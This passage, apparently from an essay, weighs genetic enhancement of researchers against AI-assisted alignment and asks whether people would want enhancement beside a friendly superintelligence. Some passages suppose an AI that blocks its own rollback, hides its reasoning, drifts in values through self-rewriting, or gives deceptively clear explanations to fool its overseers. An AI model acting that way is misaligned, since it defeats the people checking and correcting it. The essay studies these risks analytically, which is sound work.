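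One participant in the discussion found it acceptable if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the other 99% could deal with them and even a psychopath would want protection from a hostile AI. An AI with bad values is harder to outnumber because it can copy itself.

Millidge imagines enhancement on a much larger scale than Yudkowsky and Soares do. If each enhanced child cost $100,000 and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on them, as it might on data centres, there would be ten million more each year. They would soon run the economy, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill. A few thousand researchers among eight billion people would be much less of a threat if they didn't have sole control of the first superintelligence, but the plan roughly gives them that control.

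Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people could reasonably worry about a power grab. They think the problem is manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, become smarter only slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Their answer depends mostly on the institution, which they don't describe in any detail.

Some of the controls Millidge counts on are also getting weaker. The newest AI models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so their makers learn less from reading it than they used to. Restoring an earlier version only helps if somebody notices the fault before the AI can block the restoration.

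The best argument for the biological route is that it is slow. At the current rate, AI's time horizon would double 13 times in a four-year term of government, while the first children from a new enhancement programme would only reach nursery school. A legislature could hold inquiries and change the rules, and voters could replace it, before any of those children learned algebra. The reply to Millidge makes the general point that more human thought can go into each step. It also mentions natural limits, such as skull size and the finite number of helpful variants in the human population.

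Millidge agrees that people would get a warning, since they would have 10 to 20 years after the first enhanced children were born to watch them and prepare. But they would still be children for most of that time, and how pleasant someone is at 12 is weak evidence of how she would act at 40 with control over humanity's future.

### Could a halt last long enough?

A 20-year halt in AI development would be too short for any genetic method. Millidge expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years and the children at least 20 more to grow up, so he puts the first large effects 40 to 50 years away. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay thought $200 million to $1 billion might produce strong genetic enhancement within 5 or 10 years. Even then, a child would need about 27 years to finish a doctorate, so the research would start only after 32 to 37 years. A 20-year halt would be long enough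 only if somebody found a way to enhance adults, but so far drugs do little and implants help people communicate rather than think.

A halt also has to last that whole time. If it has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 30% chance of lasting 40 years. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk has to stay below about 1.7% through ten American presidential terms and any wars and recessions.

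A long halt would also get harder to enforce over time. Suppose the computing power needed to train the same AI halves every two years as researchers find better methods. After 20 years, a project that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 100. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but 100 would fit in an office. The halt would therefore have to restrict research as well as data centres, or lower the permitted number of chips every few years.

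By December 2026, no government had ordered companies to stop making AI more capable. American state laws on advanced AI mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Proposals in Congress would let officials block dangerous models, but none has passed, and blocking a model is a much smaller step than stopping AI research for 40 years.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarizes the older objection that a slowdown would mostly restrain the careful companies in the United States and leave the lead to reckless ones or to other countries. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it doesn't matter who builds a superintelligence if nobody can control it. That is a reason for every country to want a halt, but only once its government believes the argument.

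Governments can keep a ban in place for a long time. The US Congress has blocked trials of embryo editing for pregnancy since 2015, through changes of president and congressional majority. But very little money was at stake, so this is weak evidence that a ban on AI would last. The plan also needs embryo editing, so Congress would have to relax its position on that while becoming far stricter about AI. Many voters would want only the stricter AI policy.

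Some people want a long halt to AI development for reasons other than human enhancement. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai argues that several problems probably can't be solved without a pause of perhaps several decades, even if AI never tries to take over. For instance, we may need to understand consciousness before we know how to treat AI systems, and advanced AI may naturally concentrate power in a few hands. If governments stopped AI development for reasons like these, enhancement research could use the time with few added drawbacks.

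### Does intelligence bring judgement?

The plan requires people who can tell a sound design from one that only seems sound. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who thought they were close to making gold. They hope enhanced researchers would expect to succeed only when they were going to succeed.

The evidence that intelligence does this is not encouraging. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, whose research Muehlhauser cited, has found that people with high IQs often aren't correspondingly rational. Clever people are about as prone as others to favour evidence that supports their own side. Muehlhauser suggested that atheism keeps rising above an IQ of 140, and took this as a sign that rationality does too. But a reader pointed out that the study behind this claim hadn't measured IQ, and showed only that the most eminent scientists were less religious than other scientists.

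A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay tried a rougher test. The commenter concluded that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence, because there may be 11 million people with an IQ above 145 (later estimates in the same discussion ran from 1 million to 7.5 million) and almost none of them are doing anything about the danger from AI. I don't think that follows, because almost nobody of any IQ works on the problem. The test should be whether very clever people are more likely to work on it than everyone else. They probably are, though that may only be because the jobs go to clever people.

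Cleverness without judgement could do great harm. Suppose that when an ordinary team announces a safe design, it is right one time in ten, and an enhanced team is right six times in ten. The world might ignore the ordinary team but believe the enhanced one, and the halt would then end with a 40% chance of catastrophe. Benson-Tilsen compares the general problem to a three-year-old who suddenly has the strength of an adult but not the self-control.

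He would like enhancement to cover wisdom too, which his definition of intelligence includes. In practice, he says, researchers can raise only what they can measure, which is mostly IQ. There is no accepted test of wisdom to give half a million people, so nobody can build a polygenic score for it. He puts some hope in good parenting and the society the children grow up in.

I know of no good evidence that higher intelligence makes people kinder or crueller, so the practical answer may be to select people for their character. If a programme produced a thousand brilliant adults, their teachers and colleagues would have watched them for 25 years or more, and an institution could choose the fifty who had been honest when it was against their interests. This would rule out people of obviously bad character, but it would be less good at detecting those who behave well only while they have no power.

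### Getting AI to do the work instead

Most people who work on AI safety prefer a more gradual approach. Scott Alexander's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes it as keeping AI companies honest, helping the responsible ones stay competitive, and studying how AI systems form goals, then deciding what to do when the danger is clearer. Many of these people also expect AI to do much of the alignment research, because it is available now, works quickly, and doesn't need 27 years of education as a human researcher does.

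The choice depends heavily on how dangerous you think AI is. Alexander reports that people who take the gradual approach put the chance of disaster at something like 5, 15 or 30%, while MIRI's figure seems to be between 95 and 99%. At the present rate, about 2.5 billion people would die during a 40-year halt. That is some 30% of everyone alive, and a friendly superintelligence might have saved many of them. If the risk from going ahead is 15%, the halt could lose more of today's lives than it saves, although extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. If the risk is 97%, almost any attempt at delay is worthwhile, even one that will probably fail.

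Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that has defeated the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous. They also argue that nobody could train it for the task in the usual way, because nobody has the right answers to check its work against. I find the second point stronger than the first. Much useful work, such as running experiments, writing code and looking for faults in other models, doesn't require solving the whole problem, and current systems can do some of it. But at some point a person has to decide whether a long argument for the safety of a new machine is correct, and they can't rely only on the machine that wrote the argument.

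Dai also worries about this gap. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, he discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science. It might not, because philosophy doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or trials to finish, so AI could in principle speed it up more than it speeds up biology. But people can easily train AI on problems whose answers they can check, and philosophy has very few of those.

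A halt on more capable AI would still leave people with the AI they already have. The alternative to enhanced researchers is therefore many ordinary ones with today's models and 40 years to think, a much better team than Dai could have imagined in 2011. Enhanced researchers would have to add something this team lacked, most likely the ability to check arguments that nobody else could follow.

Without a halt, AI-assisted research is clearly the better use of money, because it could produce something in time and genetic enhancement could not. If there is a long halt, there is enough money to fund both, since even the $1 billion that the hopeful commenter wanted for genetic enhancement is tiny next to what companies spend on data centres. The genetic work has to start early to be useful, because the children can't begin growing up until researchers have finished it.

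## Whether people would still have reason to be enhanced

Some people want enhanced researchers so that they can make AI safe. Once a friendly superintelligence exists, people are no longer needed for that work, or for most other work. To see whether any reason for enhancement would remain, suppose a 58-year-old woman named Ruth lives some years after people have built one. It provides her home, food and medicine, and answers any question she asks. One day it offers her a safe treatment that would let her remember twice as much of what she reads and hears, and follow arguments twice as long as she can now. Nobody needs her to accept. The superintelligence has already made any discovery she might make afterwards, or could make it within hours.

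The redundancy argument assumes that people want enhancement mainly for what it would let them achieve. If that were the only reason anyone wanted it, Ruth might as well turn it down.

### What the machine can't do for her

Ruth likes Bach. The machine can tell her that a fugue has four voices and that one of them is playing the tune upside down, but it can't hear the fugue for her. If she can't follow four melodies at once, she will miss part of the music however good the explanation is.

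Ruth could ask for the pleasure of understanding instead. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life once technology has solved every practical problem, describes a future in which people can have any feeling on request, including Einstein's excitement at first glimpsing relativity. But Ruth would then feel that she had understood something when she hadn't. If that bothers her, she has a reason to want the treatment that has nothing to do with results.

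Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) makes a similar case for much larger changes. He calls someone posthuman if their health, thinking or emotional life greatly exceeds what anyone could now reach without new technology. He argues that for most people there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He asks only how well the life would go for the person living it, and sets aside cost, risk and the effects on society. His argument suits Ruth's situation because the machine has already dealt with those.

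He imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints, but nobody who will ever pay or applaud them. He guesses that the most musical prisoners would work at their music at least as hard as the others. An extra $100 matters far less to a millionaire than to a poor person, but extra ability doesn't seem to matter less to people who already have a lot of it. If every gain in musical ability is worth having up to the level of the best musicians alive, it would be odd if the next gain were worth nothing.

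Bostrom bases this guess on anecdotes, and he admits that the best musicians may be the people who cared most about music to begin with. If so, their eagerness might not show how much the ability is worth to anyone else. Ruth, who has never practised anything for long, might get less out of the treatment than they would.

The argument also assumes that people who have an ability can judge its worth better than people who lack it. Bostrom makes the same point about paraplegia. Many able-bodied people think it would make their lives not worth living, but most people who become paraplegic find that they were wrong. Ruth could be just as wrong about life with a better mind. But the example also shows how well people adapt to their circumstances. If she would be content either way, her contentment afterwards is weak evidence that she chose well.

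People's answers to imaginary offers aren't very reliable either. In one survey that Bostrom cites, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when they were later asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress, 64% said yes. Bostrom suspects that the conditions made the question sound more like a real choice. Someone who turned down Ruth's treatment in a survey might therefore accept it if a clinic offered it.

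Bostrom also points out that people have tried few of the possible kinds of life. They are like a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes and the sea. Even before exploring, the tribe should expect so much land to contain something valuable, along with some swamps. Bostrom agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The number of untried kinds of life is a good reason to explore them, but only if the people who try them can go back.

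Ruth could have a reason to seek pleasures she can't imagine. Bostrom (2003), in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, supports this idea with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as possible. A small child can't see why adults care so much about romantic love, but may later be very glad of it. In the same way, music that Ruth can't yet follow could already be valuable to her.

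### When nobody needs her effort

Free food and perfect health would not give Ruth these pleasures. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2007), a being from the future tells present-day people that they would have to acquire new capacities to live as it does. But Ruth also has to fill her days, and it is less clear that a better mind would help with that.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom compares practical necessities, such as paying the rent and brushing our teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton because they give our lives a shape. He wonders whether people without them would become "contented pleasure blobs".

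Matthew Hammerton's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two stages of human redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines do nearly all the paid work, and people need a culture that teaches them to enjoy their leisure. In "deep redundancy", even self-improvement takes no effort. Tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles while she slept, and AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Portuguese.

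Some kinds of enhancement would therefore make the problem worse. If Ruth has spent two happy years learning Portuguese, an overnight edit that made her fluent would take away her reason to study. Doubling her memory would not, because she would still have to learn the language, only faster. In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggests that people with extremely long lives might save some mysteries for later, like bottles of a rare champagne. That gives Ruth a reason to take her time, but a weaker reason to refuse enhancement, since a better mind could also take on questions that she doesn't yet understand well enough to ask.

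How much the treatment would add to the meaning of Ruth's life depends on what makes a life meaningful. Hammerton describes the philosopher Thaddeus Metz as holding that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. If the machine makes all human effort redundant, Ruth's effort would still be redundant if she were cleverer. Bostrom thinks it might be enough to love and appreciate what is good. If he is right, a better mind could matter more in Ruth's world than in ours, because appreciating things is most of what she has left to do. Hammerton complains, fairly, that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory systematically against its rivals, or say how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

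Some of the benefits would disappear if everyone accepted the offer, because they depend on being ahead of other people. If Ruth wants a better memory to beat her sister at Scrabble, the advantage will last only until her sister's memory is improved too. Other benefits would remain, such as Ruth's enjoyment of the fugue, which doesn't depend on what her sister can hear.

### Living beside greater minds

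Even people who fill their lives with pursuits such as music and learning Portuguese may feel insignificant next to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* makes this complaint about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Superintelligent Minds run its major ships and population centres. Its people live in perfect health for about four hundred years and then choose to die, without seeming to get any smarter as they age. When they want something, they ask a Mind. The Minds don't need them, Yudkowsky writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed".

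He compares them to the children in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, who help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch although Aslan has no obvious need of them. It wouldn't comfort Ruth much if the machine gave her a small job that it could instantly do better itself.

Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's people should grow into Minds themselves, at whatever speed makes for a good life. If the machine can follow arguments a million times as long as Ruth can, she would have to double that length 20 times to catch up, even if the machine never improved. At one doubling every ten years, she would be 248 at the last one.

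One reader objected to the idea of people growing at a comfortable speed because somebody would want to become a Mind immediately, leaving everyone else in that person's shadow. The superintelligence could limit how fast people grow, but it would then be holding some people back to protect other people's pride.

Yudkowsky also suggests keeping superintelligences from taking part in life alongside people. He wanted the first one to have no experiences of its own, partly so that its makers would not create a new main character to replace humanity.

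Chess is a similar case. Computers play far better than people, but tournaments don't let them compete, and interest in chess has grown since Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. This suggests that Ruth can enjoy what she does without catching up with the machine. But a chess computer doesn't run the players' hospitals or settle their political disputes, and a machine that did would be much harder to keep in the background.

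### What she might lose

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks supporters of radical enhancement underestimate its drawbacks. According to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines moderate enhancement as raising abilities to levels within or close to what people can now reach, and radical enhancement as raising them far beyond that. Agar accepts some moderate enhancement but opposes the radical kind.

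The same treatment could give one person an ability that others already have and take another person beyond any human so far. If Ruth's memory is average, doubling it might give her one that a few people already have. Doubling a memory champion's might give them a far better memory than anyone has ever had.

Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, argues that many of the things people care about most depend on human-level abilities. We care about Jane Austen's novels, for example, because of what we learn from them about human beings. Suppose Ruth, who loves Austen and has been married to Tom for thirty years, is offered enhancement. After ten doublings, she might find *Emma* too simple to enjoy, and talking to Tom might feel like talking to a toddler. She would probably have other pleasures. But she loves Tom now, and the prospect of not minding his loss is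 hardly a reason to accept the offer.

Bostrom would answer that people already go through changes this large when they grow up. Adults lose interest in their childhood toys, and nobody thinks they should have stayed children. Agar replies that most children want to grow up, so the wishes of their future adult selves have some authority over them. This is why parents shouldn't let an eight-year-old join the army, however well she argues for it. An adult who doesn't expect to become posthuman has no future posthuman self whose wishes could have that authority, so Ruth can ignore what an imaginary superior version of herself would think of her marriage, even if that version would think it worthless.

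On Lewis's theory, Ruth should care about what she would want if she knew everything relevant and could think perfectly clearly, but Agar thinks she can stand by what she loves now. Agar's view is more plausible for her marriage than for her love of Bach's music, because she has made promises to Tom.

Agar also denies that gradual change would solve the problem, since dementia is bad even when it comes on slowly. He is right about that, but dementia takes abilities away, and Ruth's treatment would add to hers. Bostrom thinks people can gain a great deal and remain themselves, especially if they choose each step freely and keep their old abilities, memories and relationships. He says that somebody who has learned to enjoy Schoenberg may still love a simple folk song.

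That is probably true of songs, but a marriage also depends on what the other person wants. Bostrom describes a Mr. Bloggs who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, and she doesn't want him to become posthuman. Bostrom concedes that becoming posthuman might then be bad for Mr. Bloggs. If Tom doesn't want the treatment, their marriage could easily survive one doubling but might not survive ten.

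Agar also thinks it matters how people acquire an ability. A player with a brain chip as powerful as Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million chess positions a second, would miss Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years. Bostrom says that an Olympic medal loses its value if you cheat to win it, but health is just as good however you recover it. Being able to follow a fugue seems more like health, since Ruth isn't trying to beat anyone and would still have to sit and listen.

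Agar thinks that, given his own values, it would be a mistake for him to become a posthuman or a chimpanzee, though he doesn't think either is worse than a person. He expects it would be a mistake for most other people too, but someone who cares more about mathematics than about anybody they know might reasonably decide differently.

### The Shakespeare Test

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more worried about humanity as a whole. His *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which a future civilization would pass if it could still appreciate Shakespeare and see its own life reflected in the plays. If families, lovers and enemies had changed so much that the plays no longer described them, Hoel would call that a horror. He has no such objection to ending disease or even death, since the people would still be recognizably human.

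Ruth would pass this test after one doubling, and she might enjoy *King Lear* more than she does now. She might not pass after 20 doublings. So Hoel's test doesn't count against the offer she has received, although it might be a reason to stop at some point.

Hoel also argues that human ethics can't judge minds very different from ours. For example, we don't know what murder would mean to a digital mind that can copy itself endlessly. But if we can't judge such a future, we can't call it a horror either, so this argument supports only caution. His verdict depends on a separate claim, that being human is valuable in itself, apart from any happiness it brings. He points to *Brave New World*, where drugs keep everyone happy but nobody has real human relationships, and to the plaster casts at Pompeii of mothers sheltering their children. These examples are good reasons to think that human relationships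 matter, but they don't show that better memories would make people's relationships worse.

Hoel admits that his preferred future would also be a horror, because people who stay as they are will go on having racism and wars, and possibly another holocaust. One commenter wanted to edit human nature so that people no longer care more about a small inconvenience today than a catastrophe tomorrow. A friendly superintelligence would make Hoel's position easier to defend, since it could prevent many of the disasters without changing anyone's brain. People could stay as they are and suffer much less for it, but they would depend on the machine to keep preventing those disasters.

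### Checking that the machine is still friendly

Ruth's machine is friendly by assumption, but Ruth can't be sure of that. She knows it has treated people well so far. However, it may have rewritten itself many times since people built it, and one of those changes could have slightly altered what it cares about. If nobody can follow its reasoning, people might not notice the change until the machine started to treat them badly, and by then it would control their food supply.

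People could also lose influence without a sudden change in the machine. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies have served people partly because they depended on people, for instance as workers and taxpayers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to correct them. A better mind might help Ruth see this happening, but it wouldn't make anyone need her work again.

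Clear explanations would not show Ruth that the machine is friendly, because an unfriendly machine would have every reason to give explanations that seemed just as clear. A truly friendly machine would probably explain its decisions honestly in terms she could follow and warn her about its own faults, but she can't assume that it is friendly when that is what she wants to find out.

Suppose Ruth starts out 90% sure that the machine is friendly and then studies its explanation of a plan. She would find nothing wrong with a friendly machine's explanation, but an unfriendly machine's explanation would fool her 95% of the time. If she finds nothing wrong, she should be only about 90.5% sure that the machine is friendly. If the treatment let her catch half of the false explanations, finding nothing wrong should make her about 94.7% sure. More importantly, her chance of catching a machine that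 was deceiving her would rise from 5% to 50%.

An honest explanation might still be too hard for Ruth to understand. As Bostrom points out, people can't visualize a twenty-dimensional sphere, and even a friendly teacher couldn't change that. Some decisions about how to run a whole world may have no accurate summary that a human could understand. One doubling would let Ruth understand a few more of them, but she would have to take the rest on trust.

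If a person wanted to check the superintelligence and let it enhance her for that purpose, this would be as risky as letting an untrusted AI write to her brain through an implant. To check the superintelligence, people would need an enhancement whose effects they could test without its help, preferably one they had developed before they came to depend on the superintelligence.

People might want better minds for politics even if they trusted a superintelligence completely. Yudkowsky asks whether people should grow up first and then decide what sort of galaxy to create, or let a superintelligence decide for them. Even if a superintelligence could predict exactly how people would vote if they were wiser, they might still prefer to become wiser and vote themselves, just as most people would rather choose their own spouse than have someone else correctly predict the choice.

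### An offer she can refuse

Ruth can expect a friendly machine to give her the treatment if she wants it and would be better off with it. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, people in the world Bostrom imagines can change their mental abilities, emotions and desires just by thinking.

A friendly superintelligence would also develop the enhancement treatments. Bostrom tells Bi that downloading a skill into someone's brain is a task for "mature superintelligence", and recommends reading, thinking and meditation until then. The superintelligence would therefore replace most enhancement researchers, but it would make enhancement much easier to get.

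It should also let people refuse enhancement. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, describes the view of transhumanists, who support enhancement, that individuals should have broad discretion over which technologies they use on themselves. Alexander retells a story from *Deep Utopia* in which a foundation has to spend a fortune for the benefit of a space heater. The trustees connect the heater to an AI, and the heater gradually becomes superintelligent. A character then asks whether the trustees should have agreed if the heater had asked, at the start, to remain a heater. Ruth's case is easier because she had wishes of her own before anyone offered to improve her.

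Ruth might feel safer if she could try one doubling and go back if she disliked it. Alexander wonders whether people in a deep utopia could have their IQ turned back down to 100. But the doubled Ruth would decide whether to go back, and she might no longer care about what the earlier Ruth was afraid of losing. Ruth could settle some of this in advance by telling the machine to reverse the treatment if, a year later, she no longer looked forward to dinner with Tom. The machine would then have to decide what to do if the doubled Ruth objected.
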